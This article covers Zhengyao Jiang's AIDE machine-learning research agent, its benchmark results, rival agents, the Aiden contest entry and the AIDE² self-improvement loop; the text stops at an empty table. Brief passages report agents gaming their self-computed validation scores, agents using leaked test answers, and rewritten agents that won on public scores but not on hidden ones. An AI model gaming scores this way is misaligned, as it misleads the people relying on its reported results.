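# Zhengyao Jiang and the AIDE agent in the debate on automating machine-learning research

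## Who Zhengyao Jiang is and how AIDE works

Zhengyao Jiang is a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Weco AI, a company that builds agents for machine-learning work. An agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as running code, and respond to the results. Jiang is known in the debate on automated research mainly for AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration), an agent that Weco released as open-source software in April 2024. AIDE writes a machine-learning program, runs it, and uses the resulting score to try to improve it.

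Much machine-learning research repeats a cycle in which someone has an idea, changes the code, trains a model and checks whether a score improved. An agent that can complete this cycle alone automates part of the research that produces AI systems, though how large a part is an open question. AIDE is a convenient test case because its procedure is short enough to describe in full, its code is public and outside groups have measured its performance. In 2024 it ranked first in the initial results on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests that OpenAI took from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset.

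### Career and earlier research

Jiang studied at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in Suzhou and at the University of Liverpool, then moved to University College London in 2019 for a research master's degree, followed by a doctorate under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette. Jiang's doctoral research was on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. On *Zhengyao Jiang*, a homepage from the doctoral years, Jiang describes the aim as making such learning work when the program has only a limited number of tries, as is usual outside simulations. Jiang founded Weco with Yuxiang Wu, its chief technology officer. According to *Weco AI*, a company profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, the firm was founded in 2023 and raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025, in a round led by Golden Ventures.

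Three earlier papers show the range of Jiang's work before AIDE. Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, trained neural networks to divide money between Bitcoin and eleven other cryptocurrencies and to adjust the division every 30 minutes. One small network takes the recent prices of each coin separately and scores its prospects, without any information about which coin it is. A final layer turns the scores into shares of the portfolio. The network also receives its own previous allocation, so that training can account for trading costs. In three back-tests, which replayed about 50 days of past prices each, the three versions of the system finished with between 4 and 47 times the starting sum, measured in Bitcoin. These returns assume that every order goes through at once at the last price and that the system's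 own orders never move the market. Jiang and colleagues name those assumptions as the main weakness of the work. Li (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management*, reproduced the cryptocurrency results but found that the method did worse on the stock market.

*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) addresses two weaknesses of neural networks. A network can master a task and then fail when the task changes slightly, and nobody can tell from the network why it acts as it does. The method expresses the program's behaviour as logical rules, for instance a rule for when to move block X onto block Y. It generates many candidate rules from templates, gives each a weight and adjusts the weights to increase the reward. In a task of unstacking four blocks, both the rules and an ordinary neural network came very close to the best possible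 reward of 0.94. With five blocks and no further training, the rules scored 0.915 out of a possible 0.92, while the network dropped to −0.98, slightly worse than random moves. In a game of walking along a cliff edge with random gusts of wind, the network did better than the rules from all three new starting positions, though it failed on larger grids.

In *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, a paper for the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to make planning faster. A simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom has far too many possible movements to search one by one. Their Trajectory Autoencoding Planner learns from recorded movements to compress three time steps of plausible motion into one of 512 codes, then plans by stringing codes together. It uses beam search, keeping the 64 most promising partial plans at each stage,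 and penalises plans that look unlike anything in the recordings. It made each decision within 0.05 seconds, while the closest earlier method, the Trajectory Transformer, took between 1.5 and 32 seconds depending on the task. On the robot-hand tasks it averaged 51.9 on a normalised scale, against 20.1 for the Trajectory Transformer, and on simpler walking tasks the two were about level. All the tests used simulations without chance events, and Jiang and colleagues left open whether the planner would work in simulations that had them.

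It is hard to establish how much of this work went into AIDE. AI Engineer's speaker biography, *Zhengyao Jiang*, covers the doctoral work and then describes Jiang and Wu as applying "those ideas" to automated research, without specifying which ideas or how. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), the paper that formally sets out the agent, cites none of the three papers and presents AIDE as a departure from the way reinforcement learning usually frames a problem.

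### A search through programs

Engineers had automated parts of their trial and error long before language models could write code. The older tools, called AutoML, choose from settings that an expert has listed in advance, such as the type of model, the number of layers and the learning rate. AIDE searches among programs instead, so it can try any change that someone could write in code. The language model's knowledge of common practice steers the search away from most of the hopeless changes.

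Jiang and colleagues state the task as an optimization problem. Let S be the set of all possible solutions, which here means Python scripts, and let h be an evaluator that takes a script s and returns a single number h(s), such as the accuracy of the model that the script trains. The aim is to find

`s* = argmax h(s), over all s in S`

or, in words, the script s* whose score is the highest. (Where a low number is good, as with an error rate, one flips the sign.) They call the evaluator "stateless", meaning that a script's score depends on the script alone and not on the route by which the agent reached it. A robot that has dropped a cup cannot return to the moment before, but a search over scripts can always reopen an old file, compare it directly with a new one and carry on from whichever is better.

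The score that guides AIDE's search is only an estimate of what the user cares about, which is performance on held-out data that the agent has had no chance to learn from. AIDE's scripts train a model on part of the training data and score it on the rest, known as validation data. To measure performance on held-out data in their own Kaggle tests, Jiang and colleagues kept back a separate test set whose answers AIDE never saw. The two scores can drift apart over a long run. The script with the highest of thirty validation scores will tend to be one that happened to suit that validation data, so its score on fresh data will be somewhat lower.

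The language model does not direct the search. That job falls to the harness, the ordinary code around the model that decides what the model sees, what it tries next and which result to keep. AIDE's harness stores every attempt in a solution tree. Each node of the tree is a script with its score, and each edge links a script to the one it grew out of. Searching in this way, by branching from earlier solutions and choosing which branch to extend, is called tree search. AIDE starts from an empty root and repeats four steps a fixed number of times:

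1. The language model receives one script from the tree, the base, together with a summary of earlier attempts, and writes a new script.
2. The evaluator runs the new script, which either produces a score or crashes.
3. The harness adds the script and its result to the tree, as a child of the base.
4. A search policy chooses the base for the next round.

At the end, AIDE returns the highest-scoring script in the tree, which it may have written many steps earlier. A bad late change therefore wastes a step but does not make the result worse.

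### The policy and its three operators

The search policy follows a few fixed rules and does not learn. It chooses among three operators, which are the kinds of step the agent can take on a program. It selects a new draft until the tree holds the desired number of first attempts. After that, it may select a broken script for debugging, provided AIDE has not already made too many attempts on that script. Otherwise it selects an improvement, normally to the best working script so far.

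Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Visa Research, give a more detailed account in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*. They built a tool for inspecting AIDE's runs, which they set to five drafts and 30 steps in total. They say that once the five drafts exist, the policy chooses at random whether to debug or improve. It debugs a random broken script from the ends of the branches, but always improves the script with the best score. The AIDE paper lists debugging before improving and doesn't mention a random choice between them. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a policy that always debugs first could spend many steps on broken code before returning to a promising script.

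Each operator has its own prompt. For a draft, the language model outlines a brief plan, such as a type of network or a way of preparing the data, and then writes a complete program in a single file. For debugging, it reads the error messages and fixes the fault without changing the overall approach. Wang and colleagues show a typical case in which a script failed because the software it used, XGBRegressor, was missing from the machine, and AIDE replaced it with a similar tool that was available. They also describe another language model that reads the plan, code and output after each run and writes a report, which becomes feedback for later steps.

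When improving a script, the language model must propose exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) or a new way of preventing overfitting. If a step changed both the optimizer and the input data and the score rose by 0.02, nobody could tell which change helped, or whether one of them lowered the score while the other raised it more. With one change per step, the difference in score between parent and child measures the effect of that change, apart from random variation between training runs. The changes accumulate along a branch, and Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE's scripts generally grew longer and more complex as a run went on, after a slight dip at the start.

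### A summary in place of a full history

Many agents don't use a tree. In the ReAct design, a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the harness appends each action and result to one growing prompt. The agent treats everything that has happened so far as its current situation, which is the reinforcement-learning framing that Jiang and colleagues depart from. The ReAct design suits almost any kind of task. On a long task, though, the prompt fills with old code, logs and abandoned ideas until it reaches the model's input limit, and the model has to work out which earlier attempt to continue from.

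AIDE gives the model much less information. For each step, the harness supplies the base script and a summary of earlier attempts, with their scores, settings and any hints that could help with debugging, such as a mismatch in the shape of two arrays. It also includes a short description of the dataset, such as the number of rows and the column names, so the model doesn't have to look them up again. The harness chooses which script to work on, and the model only has to write a draft, fix a fault or make a single change.

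An observation from step 4 that would have been useful at step 25 is lost if the summary left it out, whereas an agent with a full history could in principle still find it. AIDE's evaluator scores each attempt without reference to earlier ones, but the model's proposals do depend on earlier attempts, through the summary. Without it, the model might suggest the same failed change again and again.

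### A worked example

In a hypothetical run, the task is to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, the score is accuracy on validation data, and the policy requires three drafts.

| Step | Operator | Base | New script | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | none | A | 0.70 | A (0.70) |
| 2 | Draft | none | B | crash | A (0.70) |
| 3 | Draft | none | C | 0.74 | C (0.74) |
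| 4 | Debug | B | D | 0.72 | C (0.74) |
| 5 | Improve | C | E | 0.78 | E (0.78) |
| 6 | Improve | E | F | 0.77 | E (0.78) |
| 7 | Improve | E | … | … | … |

Script A is a simple statistical model, B is a neural network with a coding error, and C is a model that combines many small decision trees. After these three drafts, the policy selects B for debugging, and the repaired version, D, scores 0.72. No broken scripts remain, so the policy next selects the best working one, C. Adding the number of days since the customer last logged in as an input variable produces E, which scores 0.78. The next change slows the model's learning and produces F, which scores 0.77. Because F scores lower than its parent, AIDE leaves it as it is and returns to E for step 7. An agent with a single line of work would have had to notice the drop and undo the change itself.

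The rule of extending only the best script, which rescued the search at step 7, can also trap it. Suppose that the neural network D has more potential than the decision trees, and that two good changes would raise its score from 0.72 to 0.76 and then to 0.83. AIDE will not try them, because D is never the best script. Or suppose that slower learning needed a longer training run to work well, and that the two together would have scored 0.81. The longer run would have to be added to F, but AIDE has gone back to E, and the one-change rule stops the model from proposing both changes at once. The search has then reached a local optimum, where every single change to E lowers the score even though a better script is possible elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this danger, describing AIDE's approach as "a simple greedy policy that may lead to local optima" on hard research tasks.

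Chance makes the problem worse. A gap of 0.01 between E and F may come only from the random starting point of one training run, yet AIDE treats it as final. Starting with several drafts offers some protection because it gives the search different places to begin. After that, AIDE goes on to improve a weaker branch only if it repairs a broken script there and the repaired version beats everything else. A beam search like the one in Jiang's robot planner would keep several branches in play, but each would get fewer of the same total number of steps, a real drawback when each step means training a model for minutes or hours. AIDE's greedy rule works well when a good first draft and a series of small, separate gains are enough, as is plausibly the case in many Kaggle contests. It is much less suited to research problems in which an idea's results have to get worse before they improve.

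### What Weco sells

Weco's commercial product applies the same search to its customers' code. According to Weco's *Overview*, the customer supplies the code and an evaluation script that prints a number, and the software explores a tree of variants and returns the best one. The evaluations run on the customer's own machines, and an engineer can look at every attempt or steer the search with written instructions. Weco's suggested uses for its command-line tool include rewriting GPU kernels (the low-level programs that run on graphics chips) for speed, tuning machine-learning models and refining prompts. In a 2026 case study, which AI Engineer cites, Weco reported that a customer, Vardera, had raised the precision of its fraud detection, the share of its alarms that are correct, by 18.9%. The customer defines the metric, and Weco advises against using the product where success can't be measured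 as a number.

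## How AIDE scored on benchmarks run by its makers and by others

Weco itself ran the first tests of AIDE, using Kaggle contests and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model. The full set, Weco-Kaggle, has 63 contests with data in tables, images and time series. Weco-Kaggle Lite contains 16 of the easier contests, all with data in tables. In February 2024 Weco submitted AIDE's predictions for these 16 to Kaggle by hand, so the ranks come from the real leaderboards.

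Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE finished ahead of 51.38% of the human entrants, on average across the 16 contests. The individual results vary widely. AIDE beat 92% of entrants at predicting demand for rental bikes, but only 13% in a contest from July 2021. It beat the median entrant in eight of the 16. (In the paper's table of individual contests, the true/false column for this is the wrong way round: the bike contest, where AIDE came 262nd of 3,243, has "False". Since there are eight of each, the 50% total is still correct.)

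| Method | Human entrants beaten, on average | Contests above the median |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 51.38% | 50% |
| Person using ChatGPT | 41.17% | 18.75% |
| H2O AutoML | 35.34% | 18.75% |
| AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent | 32.34% | 0% |

The test conditions put the alternatives at a disadvantage. H2O, an AutoML tool, had only 600 seconds to search. The person using ChatGPT gave it instructions only until it produced a valid submission, whereas AIDE is designed to keep improving a script after it works. AIDE's ten-point lead over the person may therefore be due as much to the extra attempts as to better ideas. A test that gave both the same number of hours would have been more informative.

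Across all 63 contests, AIDE beat an average of 48.23% of entrants. Weco estimated AIDE's rank from its score on a held-back test set. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such a test set can differ from Kaggle's own, which makes the percentiles less certain.

OpenAI researchers soon disputed the claim that AIDE beats half of human competitors. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that the models available when Weco announced AIDE would beat the median only about 10% of the time on the contests they had chosen. They concluded that Weco had chosen easier contests. That seems right, because eleven of Weco's 16 Lite contests come from Kaggle's Playground series, which is meant for practice.

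### Medals on MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench by screening 586 Kaggle contests by hand and keeping 75. They rated 22 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. These 22 also form MLE-bench Lite, which costs less to run. Another 38 are medium, and 15 are high, meaning that a solution would take the engineer more than ten hours. An agent gets 24 hours per contest and one mid-range GPU. The benchmark's main score is the medal rate, the share of attempts in which the agent's entry would have earned at least a bronze medal. In a contest with more than 1,000 teams, that means finishing in the top 10%, a much higher bar than the median that Weco used.

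The best combination, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model, won medals in 16.9% of attempts, averaged over 16 independent runs of the whole benchmark, and beat the median entrant in 29.4%. It won about seven gold medals per run, while a human needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues warn against taking that comparison too literally, because some of the contests never awarded medals, the test data differ slightly from the originals, and the agent had newer tools than many of the human entrants.

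Jiang and colleagues describe AIDE's 16.9% with o1-preview as "nearly four times" the 4.4% scored by OpenHands, a general-purpose agent. But OpenHands ran on GPT-4o, a weaker model. Their introduction gives a fairer comparison, in which both agents ran on GPT-4o and AIDE scored 8.7%, about twice as much as OpenHands. Switching AIDE from GPT-4o to o1-preview roughly doubled its score again, so the harness and the model account for about equal parts of the fourfold gap.

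AIDE's harness improves its results partly by keeping the model working. OpenHands and a third agent, MLAB, often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full 24 hours. AIDE's harness keeps prompting the model until time runs out or the tree holds 500 scripts. AIDE's makers also designed it for Kaggle contests, while the other two are general-purpose agents.

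In another comparison, on MLE-bench Lite, o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of attempts alone and in 36.4% with AIDE. Part of the gain came from fixing broken submissions, as the share of valid entries rose from 63.6% to 92.4%. But the medal rate among valid entries also rose, from about 12% to 39%, so fewer broken submissions can't explain all of the gain. The 36.4% figure has a standard error of 7.9 points, but AIDE also scored around 35% on these contests in OpenAI's larger samples.

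When Chan and colleagues extended each GPT-4o run from 24 to 100 hours, AIDE's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The rate was 17.0% when AIDE made six separate 24-hour attempts at each contest and a medal in any of them counted. A second GPU made no clear difference, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use it in the logs they inspected. If AIDE's greedy search tends to get stuck, separate attempts should do better than one long run, since each starts somewhere else. But the comparison also favors separate attempts because a single long run has to pick one script to submit without seeing the test results, while the six attempts get credit for whichever did best.

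### Research tasks on RE-Bench

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested AIDE on work closer to AI research. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven tasks, including speeding up a GPU kernel and training the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. METR scored the results of each task numerically, as AIDE requires. It compared AIDE running on o1-preview with experts from leading AI companies and universities.

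Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE led the experts on average within a six-hour limit because it could write and test code much faster. With more time, the experts caught up. Jiang and colleagues call AIDE "comparable with the top human AI scientists" on these tasks, but this claim holds only for the shorter time limits.

AIDE's best result was on the kernel, where its solution beat those of all nine experts, even though they had up to 64 hours. A kernel's speed is easy to measure accurately, so the search had a reliable score to follow. AIDE did worse on tasks with large codebases, or where one improvement took several steps. When asked to build an agent that solves programming-contest problems in Rust, AIDE kept making similar small repairs instead of trying a new strategy. AIDE's average over the seven tasks is therefore a poor guide to its performance on any one of them, and a single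 outstanding result, such as the one on the kernel, can raise the average considerably.

### Which parts of AIDE matter

None of these tests shows which part of AIDE produces its results. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to find out by changing one part at a time in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025). The team, mainly at Meta, rebuilt AIDE in its own software and ran it on MLE-bench Lite, mostly with the DeepSeek R1 model.

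Toledo and colleagues first replaced AIDE's greedy search policy with either Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes extends a branch that looks weaker in case it leads somewhere better, or evolutionary search, which keeps a changing population of scripts. Either should help AIDE escape a local optimum, but with AIDE's own operators neither did better than the greedy policy. Varying the amount of exploration in the tree search barely changed the medal rate.

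Next they kept the greedy policy and rewrote the operators' prompts. The new prompts call for simple solutions first and more advanced ones after several attempts, and encourage longer reasoning. The prompt for improving a script now includes only other attempts that grew from the same parent, to encourage the model to try something different. The prompt for debugging includes the whole chain of earlier fixes, so that the model doesn't undo a fix and then repeat it. The medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. Monte Carlo tree search with the new operators reached 47%.

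Jiang and colleagues credit AIDE's success largely to its tree search and to the short summaries that keep its prompts manageable. Toledo and colleagues found that AIDE's medal rate stayed almost the same when they removed the summary of earlier attempts, which counts against the part about summaries. They didn't test an agent without any tree, so the tree may still matter.

Changing the software and hardware had a larger effect than changing either the operators or the policy. AIDE with o1-preview scored 35.2% on Lite in OpenAI's tests and 45.9% in Meta's software on a much more powerful GPU. A ten-point gap between two agents in different papers may therefore have little to do with the agents.

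Toledo and colleagues also measured how far AIDE's validation scores drift from its results on held-out test data. Over 24 hours the validation scores kept rising, while the medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly. If AIDE could have searched and chosen its final script using the test scores, its medal rate would have been 16.6 points higher. More than 60% of that gap came from the final choice alone, as AIDE's tree often contained a script good enough for a medal but AIDE submitted a different one. Across the agents in the study, submitting the three scripts with the best validation scores and counting the best result added about ten points.

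A longer search does not solve this problem. When Toledo and colleagues let the agents run for 90 hours, AIDE's results stopped improving, and the greedy agent with the new operators reached about 53% before its results began to decline. *AIRA₂* (2026), a follow-up from Meta, attributes part of the problem to agents "gaming" the scores they report. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. AIDE is vulnerable to this because each script computes its own validation score.

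### Two rival designs

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *MLE-STAR* that AIDE can only use methods its language model already knows, which are often out of date. In image contests, for example, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a type of network from 2015, according to a Google blog post by Yoon and Nam (2025). The agent they propose, also called MLE-STAR, first searches the web for recent models suited to the task. It then alters or switches off parts of its script to see which one affects the score most, and tries several changes to that part.

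Nam and colleagues also object that agents such as AIDE modify the whole script at once. This is hard to reconcile with AIDE's rule of one change per step, although the language model does write a complete new script each time. A better-founded complaint is that AIDE may move on too soon, adjusting the input data in one step and the type of model in the next without exploring either thoroughly.

*MLE-STAR* reports as its main result a medal rate of 63.6% on MLE-bench Lite, compared with 25.8% for AIDE. The agents again ran on different models, with AIDE using Gemini 2.0 Flash and MLE-STAR using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini 2.0 Flash for both agents, Nam and colleagues report 43.9% for MLE-STAR, still a large improvement.

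*Reasoning as Gradient* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tree search itself becomes inefficient as models improve. Tree search reduces each experiment to a number and uses it to choose which script to keep. A model that reasons well could also use the logs and error messages, which might show why a script did badly and what to change. The paper's agent, Gome, runs four lines of work in parallel. In each one, the model diagnoses the latest result and proposes the next change, and all four share a record of the changes that worked. The title uses "gradient" by analogy with ordinary training, where a gradient shows which way to adjust a model's parameters, but Gome does not compute one.

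The description of tree search is somewhat unfair to AIDE, which does feed a written report on each run into later steps. But Zhang and colleagues also built a version of Gome that uses Monte Carlo tree search, with the same prompts and infrastructure, and compared the two on the full MLE-bench with a 12-hour limit. These are some of the medal rates:

| Model | Gome | Gome with tree search |
|---|---|---|
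| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 28.0% |

Tree search did better with the weakest models and worse with the strongest. The differences in the first three rows are small, and each is based on two or three runs, so it's unclear exactly how strong a model must be before tree search loses its advantage. The seven-point gap with GPT-5 is more convincing support for the general argument, but it doesn't fully settle whether the argument applies to AIDE, because Zhang and colleagues copied AIDE's scores from earlier reports and did not run it with GPT-5.

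### AIDE's scores as history

AIDE's 2024 results are now far behind the best. AIDE with o1-preview has a medal rate of 17.12% on OpenAI's public leaderboard, which is part of the *MLE-Bench* code page. By February 2026, twenty entries ranked above it. An agent called Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, led with 77.78%, followed by LoongFlow with 62.66%. The makers of both disclosed that their agents used leaked test answers. In one contest, for example, a field in the data reveals the outcome the agent has to predict. The best entries without such a disclosure were MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both at 61.33% and both running mainly on Gemini 3 Pro.

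It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from better agents and how much from better models. R&D-Agent reached 22.40% with o1-preview in May 2025, about five points above AIDE with the same model. That gain is small compared with the rise to 61%, which suggests that newer models account for much of the difference. The leaderboard has no entry for AIDE with a newer model to confirm this.

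*MLE-World* (October 2026) uses AIDE as its starting point and describes it as the base of most later agents for this kind of work. Weco has since developed stronger versions, one of which outscored the original in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

AIDE has performed worse in tests beyond Kaggle. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two later agents, using GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models, on 20 challenges from medical-imaging competitions. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts, because the agents lacked specialist knowledge and handled the engineering badly. The newer agents had the same problems as AIDE.

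*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, compared AIDE with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and with The AI Scientist, an agent that tries a wide range of ideas without pursuing any very far. The AI Scientist found better methods than the other two, apparently because of that breadth. This result is compatible with Toledo and colleagues' finding that more exploration didn't help AIDE, because they varied which script AIDE extends. The AI Scientist varies the ideas themselves, which in AIDE come from the operators.

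### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Kaggle contests and many of their winning solutions are public, so a language model may have been trained on them, and a medal could partly reflect memorization. Jiang and colleagues reply that they found no significant correlation between AIDE's performance and how recent a contest was. This is weak evidence against memorization, since the training data could have included material about both old and recent contests.

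Chan and colleagues tested for contamination more directly. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each contest's web page and most popular discussions, and found no link between familiarity and AIDE's score. They also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make them harder to recognise, and AIDE's medal rate with GPT-4o was 8.4%, against 8.5% with the originals. They found no plagiarism when they compared the medal-winning code with public solutions. These checks make wholesale copying unlikely, but a model could still reuse a winning strategy in new code. The familiarity and rewriting tests also covered only GPT-4o, while the best score came from o1-preview. Jiang and colleagues accept that contamination can be ruled out completely only by entering an agent's solutions in live competitions.

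## Two experiments of 2026: an agent in an open competition and an agent that rewrites itself

In spring 2026 Weco entered its agent Aiden in a live competition. Aiden is a successor to AIDE that publishes its results for others to use. In a second experiment, called AIDE², Weco had one research agent rewrite the code of another and measured whether the rewritten agent got better at research tasks.

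### Aiden in Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran the contest, Parameter Golf, partly to find people to hire. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train the best language model they could, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 MB. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Better predictions take fewer bits, so lower is better. OpenAI's simple baseline scored 1.22.

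Entrants submitted their work as pull requests, which are public proposals to change shared code, so they could read and build on each other's ideas. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. OpenAI reran every record and confirmed that each had beaten the previous best.

Like AIDE, Aiden proposes changes, tests them and keeps those that help, a method people began to call autoresearch in 2026. It also looks for ideas in research papers, other entrants' pull requests and the logs of its own past runs. When a change works, a "quality gate" checks that it follows the contest rules and that the gain is more than noise. Aiden opens a pull request only if the change passes. It also revises its own prompts and tools as it works.

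In the conference talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang (2026) reported that Aiden set seven of the 47 accepted records in about 22 days, while the most successful human set three. Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments on one H100 node (a single server), or roughly one every 24 minutes. Of its submissions, 28% became records. That implies about 25 submissions, or one for every 50 or so experiments, so Aiden was fairly selective about what it submitted.

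The slides of the talk, published as *An AI Agent Became the #1 Contributor in OpenAI's Hiring Challenge* (Jiang, 2026), give an average acceptance rate of 4.7%. But 47 records out of 2,000 submissions is only about 2.4%, so Jiang must have used a narrower count of submissions, perhaps excluding OpenAI's separate track for experimental entries.

Jiang also used a version of the academic h-index to measure how much other entrants drew on Aiden's work. Aiden scored 10, meaning at least ten of its pull requests had at least ten citations each, and the next contributor scored 7. Since Aiden set only seven records, at least three of the widely cited pull requests were not records. The measure favors whoever holds the lead, because many entrants started from the current best entry and made a small change to it.

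### One record, step by step

One of the seven records shows what Aiden's contribution consisted of. It began with an earlier entry that scored 1.0719.

| Version | Bits per byte | Within 16 MB? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier entry | 1.0719 | Yes |
| With gated attention | 1.0680 | No |
| With quantization added | 1.0718 | Yes |
| With the CaseOps tokenizer added | 1.0655 | Yes |

Aiden found gated attention in a paper from the team behind the Qwen language models. This technique adds parameters that control how much of the attention mechanism's output passes to the rest of the network. The score improved, but the extra parameters pushed the file over the size limit. Aiden then worked out a way to quantize them, or store them with fewer bits. The file fit within the limit again, but nearly all the gain disappeared.

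Another entrant, romeerp, then published CaseOps, a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads). It marks capital letters with separate tokens, without losing information. Aiden spent about five days combining CaseOps with the other two changes, and the result set a record of 1.0655.

Jiang describes the three ideas as having "a huge synergy", while the slides label CaseOps "the real improvement". Both descriptions have some support. Aiden's first two changes together gained only 0.0001 before CaseOps, and romeerp's entry with CaseOps had already reached 1.0678. But Aiden's version beat that entry by 0.0023, so Aiden did more than copy the tokenizer. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from gated attention, because the two entries may have differed in other ways.

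Jiang says that almost all the ideas behind Aiden's records came from people: from research papers, other entrants and similar communities. Some came from notes in which a researcher had abandoned an idea as too hard to implement. A very small number were Aiden's own and came from trying to stay within the size limit.

OpenAI's retrospective is consistent with this. It highlights nine record-track submissions, including one from dexhunter, the account that Aiden used, but does not name Aiden. That entry built on an earlier attempt by raahilshah and got a more thorough method of compressing the trained model to work. OpenAI lists it under quantization and CaseOps under new modeling and data ideas.

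### Why seven against three is not a controlled comparison

OpenAI reports that the vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents, so the contest mostly compared an autonomous agent with people who had agents of their own. Aiden may also have had up to 40 times as much computing power as the average entrant. Jiang estimates that it used at most 4% of the contest's visible computing power while setting 15% of the records, but an equal share among 1,000 participants would be 0.1%.

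The number of records also depends on timing. A small gain counts as a record if it arrives before anyone else's, and an agent that runs day and night can respond to a new idea within hours. A controlled test would have given several agents and several people the same hardware and the same 22 days, and would have been repeated. Without testing an ordinary coding agent under those conditions, we can't tell how much Aiden's harness added to the model inside it.

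Weco has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers companies early access to Aiden as an "autonomous ML engineer". OpenAI reproduced the records, so they don't depend on Weco's word, but the figures for computing power and influence are Jiang's own.

### How AIDE² works

AIDE² applies AIDE's search method to AIDE's own harness. The harness is code, so a search that improves scripts can also improve it, if the result can be scored. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a September 2026 paper by Jiang and four colleagues at Weco, describes two nested loops.

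In the inner loop, a research agent works on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both the language model's fees and the cost of running the code. The agent sees a public score while it works. When the money runs out it hands in one solution, and the system scores that solution on private data that the agent has never seen. The average of the private scores is the agent's grade:

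`g(a) = [r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + r_T(x_T)] / T`

Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks, x₁ is the solution the agent submitted for the first task, and r₁(x₁) is that solution's private score.

The outer loop searches through agents instead of scripts. At each step, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, it becomes the basis for the next rewrite.

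The budget is fixed, so a new version can't win simply by using more resources. The hidden grade makes it harder to win by exploiting the public score. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public score but not on the private one.

Weco calls this recursive self-improvement, meaning a loop in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version starts the next round. In the main run, however, Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years, wrote the proposals. The improvements accumulated in the agent it was revising, while the production agent itself did not change.

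### The eight-day run

The run began with a version of AIDE stripped of the parts specific to machine learning. Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by 0.075 in total, an average of about 0.011 each. Weco's team considers differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the rewrites may have been accepted by luck. The total rise is harder to attribute to luck. But the best of many noisy grades is likely to be inflated, like AIDE's best validation scores, so results on other tasks are better evidence.

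### What changed in the final agent

The final agent no longer follows AIDE's greedy rule of always improving the script with the best score, so weaker lines of work get further attempts. It labels each first draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and later versions of a script inherit its label. It usually chooses which label to work on by a standard rule that favors strategies with good results but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It then improves the best script with that label. Every five steps it also tries to improve the best script overall under a different strategy.

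The final agent's prompts are also much shorter. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts for drafting and improving, and some of its test runs ended early because the prompt grew too long for the model. The final agent instead includes a brief summary of the starting code and recent attempts, plus up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of the attempts have failed. Late in a run, its prompts were about a seventh as long as the starting agent's on MLE-bench and about a fiftieth as long on two other benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

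The original AIDE already gave the model a summary instead of a full history, so with this second change the loop partly restored a feature that the stripped-down starting agent lacked.

Some of the other additions did little or nothing. One rule penalizes scripts with suspiciously high scores, but when Weco's team replayed it over the test runs, it never changed which script the agent chose. Another addition fixed a grading fault in one task, where a single failed test case caused all the others to fail. Weco's team notes that AIDE² repaired this fault rather than exploiting it, but the repair could still have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research. The team acknowledges that it's unclear which changes produced the gains.

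### Results on other benchmarks

Weco then tested the agents on four benchmarks that it had not used in the run. The "step-47 agent" is the best version from the first half of the run. Each figure has one standard error after it, and higher is better.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench Lite | WeatherBench 2 | FML-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
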